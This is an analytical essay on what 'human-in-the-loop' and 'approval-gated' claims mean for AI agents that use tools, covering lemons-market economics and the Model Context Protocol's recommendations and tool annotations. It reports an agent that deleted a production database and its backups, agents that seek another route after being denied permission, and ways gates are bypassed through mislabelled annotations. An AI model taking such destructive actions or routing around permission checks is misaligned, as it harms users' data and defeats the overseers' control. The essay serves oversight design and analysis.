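# Do "human-in-the-loop" and "approval-gated" need strict definitions? Claims of human control over AI agents and their tools

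## What "human-in-the-loop" and "approval-gated" mean when an AI agent uses tools

"Human-in-the-loop" describes an automated system that a person takes part in operating. "Approval-gated" describes a system that holds some of its actions until someone or something permits them. Sellers apply both terms to AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do something, such as delete a file or send a payment. A mistaken tool call can change a bank balance or a database directly, while a chatbot's mistaken sentence does harm only if a reader relies on it. Human control is therefore a selling point for agents and the tools they use, and buyers have reason to ask how much of it they are getting.

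"Human-in-the-loop" and "approval-gated" cover very different amounts of human control. A person may study each action, click through hundreds of prompts, or grant a permission once that is then reused for hours. People disagree about whether the two terms need strict definitions before a buyer can learn anything from them.

### From a request to 4,000 deleted records

Suppose a company tells an agent to clean up its customer database. The model plans to merge duplicate entries, then remove accounts with no activity for three years. It sends a read-only query, gets back 4,000 matching accounts, and writes a second call that names an operation (delete), a table and a filter. The data is still unchanged, because the call is only text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment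 changes. The harness, which is the software around the model, handles credentials, permissions and the list of available tools, and it can forward the delete call, refuse it or hold it. If the harness forwards the call, the database server removes the records and returns a confirmation, and the agent continues to its next step or reports that the job is done.

A person can exercise control at any of five points along this path. The first is the goal. Whoever types the request can limit it to duplicates or withhold permission to delete anything. Passi and Singh (2026) call this steering in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They consider it demanding because the user has to anticipate what the agent will get wrong.

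As Zhu and Cai point out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level arguments. For example, the plan "Remove inactive accounts" looks sensible. But if the model's filter counts a blank order date as inactive, the call will also remove customers who signed up last week and haven't ordered yet, and nothing in the plan will show this.

A person who approves the call itself can catch it if the screen shows the filter and some of the matching records. This is also the last chance to stop with nothing to undo. But an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

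Watching an agent work helps only if the agent is slow enough to interrupt. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes a coding agent that misread a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read a log and stop the agent. Later review can find the mistake and, if a backup survives, repair it, but this agent had deleted the backups too. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent asks only after an irreversible act, it is providing notification rather than control.

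Working developers are spread across these positions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the study shows which practices exist but not how common they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 40.2% of respondents reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring. A seller could still describe nearly all of these people as humans in the loop.

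### Three lineages of one phrase

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" is older than AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace its current use to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person in the loop had a different job in each field.

In the sense of "human-in-the-loop" that comes from aviation, a person supervises automatic equipment and steps in to prevent harm. Mitchell and colleagues connect this sense with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which an operator loses skill and awareness as the machine does more, and so is least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

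Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it had a human supervisor whose supervision was too limited to matter. It also quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, who warned that oversight fails when the operator is merely a "rubber stamp".

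In machine learning, the human in the loop supplies data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a learning system that repeatedly sends an annotator the examples it is least certain about to label. The labels improve a later version of the system, but the annotator doesn't stop the system from doing anything.

Mitchell and colleagues give a broad definition that still covers all three jobs, in which people take part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. In the database example, a manager who must authorise the deletion is in the loop under this definition, and so is a clerk who gives the agent a thumbs-down the next morning, after the 4,000 records are gone.

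### In the loop and on the loop

Weapons policy also produced the term "human-on-the-loop". In the 2012 report, a human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matches this term to "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", which the US government's directive uses instead.

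Baum and Laux, who call the existing vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous", have since defined "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a causal test instead of a spatial image. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. They call the first role a gate and the second a switch.

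The test distinguishes designs that look alike on a screen. In one, the agent holds the delete call until the manager clicks "approve". In another, it announces the deletion and proceeds after 30 seconds unless the manager objects. An attentive manager has much the same power in both, but if the manager is at lunch, only the first design keeps the records from being deleted. Baum and Laux find this difference obscured in an older ten-step scale of automation, where a computer that acts if the human approves (level 5) is just one step below one that allows a limited time for a veto (level 6).

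The test applies to a particular process, so one person can be in the loop for deletions and on the loop for everything else the agent does. The claim "our agent has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless the seller names the actions it covers. The test also does not measure how carefully the person reviews each action, so someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without thinking, still counts as in the loop. Baum and Laux do not consider such a person an overseer, because they reserve that term for people who are systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially.

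Other writers define the term differently. A month later, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) used "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively. It used "AI-in-the-loop" instead for systems in which people keep the final decision. By this definition, an agent that deletes routine records without asking and consults a person about unusual ones has a human in the loop. Baum and Laux would apply the term only to its handling of the unusual records. Business usage is sometimes closer to theirs. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, said in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that for his company's agents the term means people must sign off on transactions the agent initiates, while "on-the-loop" agents decide more for themselves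 and bring people in for review.

### What "approval-gated" leaves open

"Approval-gated" is narrower than "human-in-the-loop" because it excludes the annotator and the clerk with the thumbs-down. It also has a recognisable core meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms have converged on the same logic, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a human decision-maker, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines approval gates similarly, as explicit human confirmation before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files or making purchases.

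That guide also offers a rule for when an agent should turn to a person:

escalate if and only if p(success) < τ, or the action is on the irreversible list, or cost > B

Here τ is a confidence threshold and B is the amount the agent may spend by itself. Whoever configures the product chooses τ, B and the list. A database administrator who trusts the nightly backups might reasonably leave record deletion off the list. The agent would then delete the 4,000 records without asking for approval, even though the product has approval gates.

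The terms also don't specify who the approver is. It could be the user who typed the request, an administrator who knows the data, or another program. Hodjat describes agents that check the work of other agents and decide when a human must step in, so a person sees only what those agents pass on.

Approval prompts also vary in detail, from "Allow the delete tool?" to "Delete these 4,000 accounts, selected by this filter?" Lecture slides from UT Austin say an approval should answer the question "Did a human accept this exact effect?" and recommend showing the action's targets, values, timing and preconditions. They also sketch a safeguard in which the software computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the proposed action, and runs the action only if its fingerprint matches the one the person approved. If the list of recipients changes after approval, for example, the fingerprints no longer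 match and the software doesn't run the action.

An approval may also outlast the action that prompted it. TrueFoundry sells a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, whose specification recommends human involvement without defining it. According to TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approval*, the gateway matches requests to its approval policies by server and tool name, and after a human approves, calls to that tool succeed for a configurable period. On that description, a manager who approves the removal of 12 duplicates also lets through a deletion of 4,000 accounts using the same tool before the period ends. The vendor documents this openly, and standing approvals are often convenient, but a buyer who knows only that the tool is "approval-gated" would not guess that one approval can cover later actions.

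### The gate and the reviewer

These gaps concern either the gate, meaning the mechanism that holds the action, or the reviewer who answers the request. The two kinds call for different evidence.

| | Question | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Does the action wait? | The delete call stays on hold until an answer arrives, and silence does not count as consent. |
| Gate | Can the agent or the user skip it? | No other tool, such as a general query tool, can remove the same records without a prompt. |
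| Gate | Is what runs what the person approved? | The table and filter are unchanged, and the filter still matches the same 4,000 accounts. |
| Reviewer | Knowledge | The manager knows which accounts the company must keep and what the agent tends to get wrong. |
| Reviewer | Information | The prompt shows the filter, the count and a sample of the records. |
| Reviewer | Time | The manager can check the sample before the next request arrives. |
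| Reviewer | Authority | The manager can refuse without penalty, and the refusal holds. |

A tester can answer the gate questions by running the product, but the answers to the reviewer questions depend partly on the workplace, so two customers with identical software may get opposite results. Passi and Singh's conditions for effective oversight are knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They hold builders responsible for making the agent's work possible to inspect and steer, and the organisations that deploy it responsible for providing time, training and authority. They call oversight without those conditions "nominal", and say one reason it is common is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Usable information can be very scarce even in trivial tasks. In one study they cite, a five-agent system answered a question about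 the birthplaces of US presidents, and a user who wanted to check its steps would have had to read 90 messages totalling 7,230 words.

Human review and the approval gate can fail independently. The gate may work perfectly while the person approves everything unread, and a careful reviewer is no help if the agent has a route around the gate. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a security vice-president at Amazon, describes agents that become fixated on deleting a database in order to upgrade it and, on learning that they lack permission, look for another path to the same goal.

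### Complaints from practitioners

People who build, sell and write about these systems have noticed that the phrase "human in the loop" commits no one to much. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns against treating human oversight as a "vague safety slogan". A columnist at SiliconANGLE (2026) called putting a human in the loop the "knee-jerk answer" of companies that sell agent governance. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, told TechTarget (2026) that it is "just a meaningless phrase" that companies use the way they say "sign this form" when no one reads the form. In the same article, the industry analyst Fern Halper complained that organisations find the phrase reassuring and leave the human role undefined.

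None of these critics measured how often the claim is hollow, and some have something to sell. Their complaints also differ. Leiva says companies name a reviewer but give that person no real power to object. Halper asks whether the human is reasoning about the work or just clicking "approved". Brandwine said in June 2026 that people asked to approve actions repeatedly do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", a problem that better wording would not fix. All three complaints are about the reviewer, and a product could fully meet Baum and Laux's definition without addressing any of them.

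On 11 July 2026, Anurag Gurtu, chief executive of the AI company Airrived, wrote that in most implementations "human-in-the-loop" is "closer to a marketing reflex than an engineering fact" (Gurtu, 2026, *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*). In his view, a real human-in-the-loop system needs defined approval gates before consequential actions and an audit trail good enough to reconstruct why the agent acted. He adds that almost every AI vendor now advertises a human in the loop on its website, and that corporate buyers have learned to look for this before they sign.

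## Why a claim that buyers cannot check loses its meaning

If almost every AI vendor advertises a human in the loop, as Gurtu reports, the claim doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Some vendors may have built controls that stop bad actions, while others may have added only a dialog box that people click through. Economists' standard account of such markets starts with the example of used cars.

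### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof argued that a car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom because its owner soon learns whether it is good or a "lemon", while a buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars. Those owners keep their cars, so the cars left for sale are mostly lemons.

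Akerlof used a small model to show that hidden quality can end trade altogether. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less, which average 0.5, so a buyer values one at 0.75 and won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners withdraw the best remaining cars and the average falls in proportion. At every price, a buyer values the average car on offer at only three-quarters of that price, so no cars are sold.

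When buyers cannot check quality, sellers have little reason to improve it, because the reward goes mainly to the whole group. A vendor that builds a better approval gate raises the average quality slightly, and every vendor using the same term shares the benefit. Akerlof also counted the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

### Quality that stays hidden after the sale

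The owner of a lemon finds out that it is bad, but buyers may never be able to judge the quality of some purchases. Darby and Karni (1973) studied these purchases in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* and named them credence goods. Schwarz (2020), in the lecture slides *Credence Goods*, quotes their description of someone who hires an expert and "can evaluate only the results and not the procedure". In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty.

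Economists now use the term "credence goods" for two somewhat different situations, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. With car repairs, customers don't know what they need but can see whether the problem is fixed. With organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, customers know what they want but can't see whether they got it.

An approval gate is more like the tuna. The buyer knows that a bad deletion should not go through, but sees only a prompt, a click and an agent that carries on working. When the agent proposes nothing harmful, a real gate and a nominal one look the same.

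Even a year without a harmful action is weak evidence that a company's approval gate works. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 10,000 requests, and a company's staff answer 50 requests a week, or 2,600 a year. Suppose also that a real gate stops every harmful action and a nominal gate stops none. About 77 of every 100 companies with nominal gates would still finish the year with a clean record, because their agents would propose nothing harmful, and so would all the companies with real gates. A buyer who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should, after a clean year, put the probability that the company's gate is real at only about 56%.

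Even an accident may not show whether the seller's claim was true. Emons points out that a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist neglected it. Similarly, the seller of a nominal approval gate can reply that the gate worked and the customer's own employee clicked "approve".

Akerlof's argument assumes that the seller knows more than the buyer about quality, so it applies more directly to the gate than to the reviewer who answers its prompts. A tester can check the gate by running the product, so its quality is hidden only from buyers who don't test. The reviewer usually works for the customer, so the seller may know no more than the buyer about how carefully the reviewer reads.

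### A market for approval gates

Suppose that half of all vendors sell real gates, which cost 70 to provide and are worth 100 to a buyer. The other half sell nominal gates, which cost 10 and are worth 20. All vendors advertise their products as "approval-gated". The figures are invented, but the argument depends only on how they rank.

Buyers who can't tell the products apart will pay no more than the average worth, which is (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60. A real gate costs 70 to provide, so its vendors either leave the market or switch to nominal gates and keep the label. When buyers realise this, they pay 20. Buyers and sellers lose the gain of 30 they would have shared on each real gate.

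Real gates could stay on the market if enough vendors were honest. If 62.5% of the gates sold were real, the average gate would be worth exactly 70, and vendors of real gates would break even at that price. But vendors of nominal gates would earn 60 on each sale, so honest vendors would always be tempted to sell nominal gates instead.

"Approval-gated" loses its meaning as the chance that a buyer who reads it will get a real gate falls from one half at the start to zero at the end. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) counts this loss of meaning as a further cost of dishonesty in a lemons market, because language becomes "cheap talk", which costs a speaker nothing and which listeners have learned to discount.

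Some of the confusion arises without dishonesty. Lee's *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality* models a seller who can only put a term on a product or leave it off, although the quality behind the term varies by many degrees. A vendor whose approvals cover one action and a vendor whose approvals last an hour can both write "approval-gated" in good faith. A definition would distinguish these two vendors, but it would not by itself stop another from lying.

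The usual remedy for lying is a certificate. Suppose an auditor tests gates for a fee of 15 and never makes a mistake. A certified real gate now costs the vendor 85 and sells for up to 100, so vendors of real gates return to the market. Nominal gates sell without a certificate for 20.

Now suppose the audit is lax and passes 40% of the nominal gates. Out of 100 vendors, 50 with real gates and 20 with nominal ones hold the certificate. The average worth of a certified product is

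(50 × 100 + 20 × 20) ÷ 70 ≈ 77

This is less than 85, so real gates leave the market again. Vendors of nominal gates have good reason to apply, because a 40% chance of selling at 77 instead of 20 is worth about 23, which is more than the fee of 15. With these figures, the certificate can keep real gates on the market only if the audit passes fewer than about 23% of nominal gates.

The quality of the test therefore matters as much as the definition. The auditor in the second case could use a perfect definition of an approval gate and still leave buyers unable to tell which claims are true. Akerlof made a similar point about schools, which in effect certify their students' abilities to employers. If a school is unreliable, its able students suffer because employers can't trust its certification.

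### Keeping a word honest without a definition

There is a reasonable case against strict definitions. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that counteract hidden quality, and the first two do not require an industry to agree on what its words mean.

Brand names work through reputation. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) analysed a market without courts, where sellers keep their promises only because a cheated customer will stop buying. They considered this most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. But a customer notices the taste at the first bite, whereas they may not notice for years that an approval gate exists in name only, and until they do, they have no reason to leave.

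Dulleck and colleagues tested reputation for credence goods in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on how well the market worked. Rasch and Waibel (2015), however, found that German garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge, and that competition weakened this incentive. Their data came from a motoring association that regularly checks garages, while the laboratory sellers had no outside tester. Reputation is likely to keep vendors of approval gates honest where somebody publishes test results or incident reports, and much less likely to where nobody does.

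In the same experiment, the market improved greatly when liability rules obliged sellers to provide a quality good enough for the buyer's problem. Only letting buyers verify what they had received brought a minor improvement at best, although theory predicted that either rule would be enough.

A guarantee could do the same for approval gates. In the example above, a vendor can gain up to 80 by passing off a nominal gate as a real one. At the accident rate assumed earlier, a nominal gate lets through at least one harmful action in about 23% of years. If the vendor promised to pay the customer 350 after any such year, the promise would cost it about 80 a year on average, which would cancel the gain from one year's sale. A vendor of real gates would pay nothing. This works if the vendor can afford to pay and both sides can agree on the cause. They may disagree if an employee approved the harmful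 action without reading it.

Large customers can also specify in the contract which actions must wait for approval, who may approve them and how long an approval lasts. They then don't need an industry-wide definition because they have written their own. Each customer has to pay to draft and test its definition, which makes sense for a bank and probably not for a company with ten employees.

Expert buyers can protect themselves in a similar way. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The doctors' knowledge did not protect other patients, presumably because surgeons can tell which patients are doctors or their relatives. Uninformed software buyers may fare better. If a vendor ships the same gate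 to everyone, small customers also benefit when a bank's security team tests it and demands a repair, but not if the vendor reserves the better gate for its most expensive plan.

Theorists disagree about whether competition alone can keep expert sellers honest. Emons (1997) proved that it can in some markets, where buyers work out a seller's incentives from prices and market shares. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled two competing repair shops with queues and found no equilibrium free of fraud. Both models concern sellers who diagnose a problem and then sell the cure, so neither transfers directly to software. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed the literature and found that every model they examined, including the optimistic ones, assumed either that buyers could verify the treatment or that a liability rule protected them from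 an inadequate one. A vendor who only prints "approval-gated" on a web page gives buyers no way to verify the claim and no such protection if it is false.

### Inflated claims about AI

Evidence that vendors exaggerate what their AI can do is easier to find than evidence that they exaggerate human control over it. The research firm Gartner (2025) used "agent washing" to mean rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and older automation tools as agents when they lack substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real". Gartner's announcement gives no method for this figure, so it is best read as an informed opinion.

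A vendor can have commercial reasons to exaggerate both a product's autonomy, which is known as agent washing, and the human control over it. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders and found that only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. Most of the others would presumably find a product easier to accept if the vendor promised that it would act by itself and also keep a person in charge.

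The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has pursued false claims about AI since launching its Operation AI Comply campaign in September 2024. It began more than a dozen such cases in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), and many of the recent ones involve claims made to other businesses. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also brought cases over statements to investors.

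The FTC has since become more lenient towards AI companies in one respect. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could produce fake customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" innovation. The law firm Skadden concluded in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agency now does less about what AI products can do but still acts against false statements about them. A company that claims to have a human reviewer when it has none would be making such a statement.

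A recent case also dealt with what counts as a person's agreement. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold small businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a markup (National Law Review, 2026). The firms had also told customers that the people overheard had opted in by accepting the terms of their apps. The FTC replied that "clicking through mandatory terms of service does not constitute 'opt-in consent'", as quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*. The FTC was writing about consent to the use of voice recordings, so a court might not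 extend its reasoning to workplace software, where an employee may click through hundreds of approval prompts in a similar way.

None of the enforcement actions in these accounts concerns a false claim of human review. Regulators may not have reached the subject yet, but such a claim would also be difficult to prove false. Regulators could establish whether Cox Media Group's service listened to conversations, but a vendor whose customers click "approve" without reading can truthfully say that a person takes part. "Human-in-the-loop" also has no settled technical meaning to test the claim against, unlike "end-to-end encrypted" in the FTC's earlier case against Zoom.

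## The Model Context Protocol: a recommendation without a definition

A technical standard could give "human-in-the-loop" a settled meaning, which it now lacks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an obvious candidate, because many agents use it to connect to their tools and its specification contains the phrase. Anthropic published the first version in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of that month's revision.

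MCP divides the work between an application and a server. The application, or host, is what the user sees, such as a chat program or a coding tool. It contains a client, which manages the connection to a server. The server offers tools from another system, such as a company's database. Developers often call the whole application the "client".

In the database example, the client first asks the server which tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, which the client passes to the model. When the model proposes the deletion, the client normally shows an approval prompt just before it sends the call to the server as a message. The server receives the same message whether a manager reviewed the filter carefully or nobody saw it.

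### SHOULD and MUST

The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol's 28 July 2026 specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It states that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Just before this, however, it lets developers choose any interface, because the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

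The MCP specification uses the capitalized words MUST and SHOULD as defined in RFC 2119, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 1997 and many internet standards follow. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. The developer doesn't have to publish the reason or get anyone to agree with it.

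A product with no approval step can therefore conform to MCP. Its developer might omit the step because the agent works at night, when nobody is there to approve its actions, or because it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can do little damage. Another developer might omit it merely because approval prompts are annoying, which is a worse reason. A buyer who knows only that both products conform can't tell which developer had the better reason.

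The same page is stricter about other matters. Servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. A client that connects over HTTP MUST reject a tool whose header labels break the formatting rules. But the page only recommends, with a SHOULD, that clients ask users to confirm "sensitive operations" and show them a tool's inputs, so a client may forward a deletion that nobody has approved.

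The page also doesn't define "human in the loop" or "sensitive operations". It recommends confirmation prompts for operations in general in one place and only for sensitive ones in another, so a client that asks about every lookup and a client that asks only about deletions are both consistent with it. A manager who has only 30 seconds to object to a deletion can also deny it, although Baum and Laux would place that manager on the loop, not in it. The recommendation to show confirmation prompts suggests that a gate was intended, but the page doesn't require the call to wait for an answer.

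A buyer could easily conclude that MCP requires consent, because the overview page of the November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But on that page, key words have their technical meaning only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The sentence is in a list of principles that, according to the page, MCP "cannot enforce" at the protocol level. The page says that implementors SHOULD build consent into their applications. A buyer could therefore fairly cite the sentence to a vendor as good practice, but would have a weak argument that a product without such consent fails to conform.

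The central wording has not changed since the first version of the Model Context Protocol, whose official tools page has the same recommendation, the same freedom to choose an interface and the same advice about sensitive operations. The Model Context Protocol (2025) tools page from November 2025 repeats the recommendation, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes made in July 2026, does not mention it.

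The July revision did make it easier for a server to ask for confirmation itself. When the delete call arrives, the server can reply that it needs more input. The client then asks the user and resends the call with the answer. The server no longer has to hold a connection open while the user decides, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that this would let the company's tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data.

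A server that uses this method still depends on the client to report the user's answer accurately. In a draft of the Model Context Protocol schema, the reply to a form consists of "accept", "decline" or "cancel" and whatever the user typed. It has no field to show that a person gave the answer, so a client could send "accept" automatically. The repeated call also carries its own copy of the table and filter, so the server should check that they match the ones the user saw.

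### Four labels and their defaults

A client that asks the user to approve every tool call will ask about many harmless ones, so it needs a way to tell a lookup from a deletion. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach tool annotations, labels that describe how a tool behaves. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers described the four that relate to risk and gave an example of how a client might use each.

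| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | If true, skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, and not only add | true | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
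| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

Suppose the database server offers one tool to search for accounts and another to delete them. The client runs read-only tools from trusted servers automatically and asks for approval before running anything else. If the server labels the search tool `readOnlyHint: true`, the client runs the search without a prompt. The delete tool has `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: true`, so the client stops and shows the manager what the agent is about to delete.

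Suppose the server's developer leaves out all the labels. The defaults describe the worst case, so the client has to treat the search tool as something that might delete records, and it asks the manager to approve both. This is the safer mistake, but the unnecessary prompts contribute to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many requests.

A label also applies to a whole tool, not to a single call. Many databases have a general query tool that can look up one account or delete them all. An honest developer has to label this tool destructive, so the client shows the same warning for a harmless lookup as for a mass deletion.

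Clients use the labels in different ways. Algis Dumbris, who develops a proxy that sits between agents and MCP servers, compared several clients in a blog post, *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026). VS Code Copilot asked for confirmation unless a tool was marked read-only. ChatGPT's developer mode displayed a "READ" or "WRITE" badge. Claude Code used `readOnlyHint` to decide which tools could run at the same time. Marking a tool read-only could therefore remove a prompt in one client, change a badge in another and affect only speed in a third.

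Some clients don't apply the cautious defaults at all. Dumbris quotes a draft of the maintainers' post, which says that many clients "don't actually follow the worst-case presumption". The published Model Context Protocol post says only that clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults. In a client that ignores them, an unlabelled delete tool may run without an approval prompt.

### Hints and contracts

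A server writes its own labels, so a malicious or careless server can mark a delete tool as read-only. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the protocol's designers argued about this before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the labels would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who had proposed the annotations, argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

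They settled on a compromise. Every label is a hint, and clients MUST treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Under that policy, a user who installs a server also accepts its labels for which tools are safe to run without asking.

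If a server marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user only has to answer an unnecessary prompt, but if it marks a destructive tool as read-only, the user gets no prompt at all. A client could protect itself by using labels from unfamiliar servers only to add prompts, never to remove them, but would then lose most of the labels' convenience.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers proposed five questions for judging new annotations. The last is "Is it a hint or a contract?", meaning whether the annotation only informs a decision or enforces one. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from somewhere else, such as the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool. For example, a company that must prevent an agent from sending data outside should block the network connection rather than rely on an annotation.

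"Approval-gated" sounds like a guarantee, so a buyer expects a deletion to wait for approval even if somebody has labelled the tool incorrectly. But if a client uses `readOnlyHint` to decide whether to show a prompt, the gate is only as reliable as that label. The client can still guarantee approval if it, or an administrator, decides which tools need approval without relying on the label. A seller who uses the phrase should be able to say which arrangement the product has.

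GitHub's MCP server shows labels working under good conditions. It has a read-only mode that removes every tool not marked as read-only. GitHub writes both the labels and the filter, so it doesn't have to trust someone else's descriptions. About 17% of users turn the mode on, a figure that Dumbris attributes to Sam Morrow of GitHub's MCP team. The rest keep tools that can make changes, which people need if they write code through the server. The figure doesn't show how many of these users see a prompt before a change.

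The March 2026 post lists five open proposals for more labels. GitHub and OpenAI employees wrote the most prominent one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they used MCP themselves. The others would mark tools that handle secrets or return unsafe output, indicate trust, or add a broad set of labels for governance. Dumbris also describes a possible `reversibleHint`, which would help someone approving an action distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

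Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI lead an interest group on the subject. Its charter, dated 20 April 2026, lists four draft proposals under discussion. One would add preflight checks, which would let a client find out more about a particular call before making it. One of the group's open questions is "How should annotations interact with trust, security, and human-in-the-loop requirements?" The tools page recommends a human in the loop but does not require one. The group can advise on an answer but cannot change the specification. In November 2026 the question was still on the group's page, and none of the four drafts was on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals.

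### How many servers label their tools

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), independent researcher Haseeb Mohammed Afsar measured how common the labels are. He selected 400 servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. Only 195 started. Together they offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Afsar had earlier examined a hand-picked set of well-known servers and found that only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so a buyer who looks only at popular servers will overestimate how common annotations are. A client that followed the defaults would have to ask about every unannotated tool in the random sample, however harmless.

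Afsar's sample covers only servers that users install on their own machines from one package library, which make up about 31% of the registry. Remote servers may be better labelled. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found the annotation fields in wide use. It also found the labels too coarse to show whether software could tell that an action had taken effect or could safely undo it, which a person approving a deletion would also want to know.

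Neither study compared the labels with what the tools do. The nearest evidence is about the tools' written descriptions. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 10,831 servers and reports thousands of cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for an input. Developers who describe inputs incorrectly probably mislabel some tools too, but this doesn't establish an error rate for labels. A vendor who uses `readOnlyHint` to skip prompts is relying on a label of unknown accuracy.

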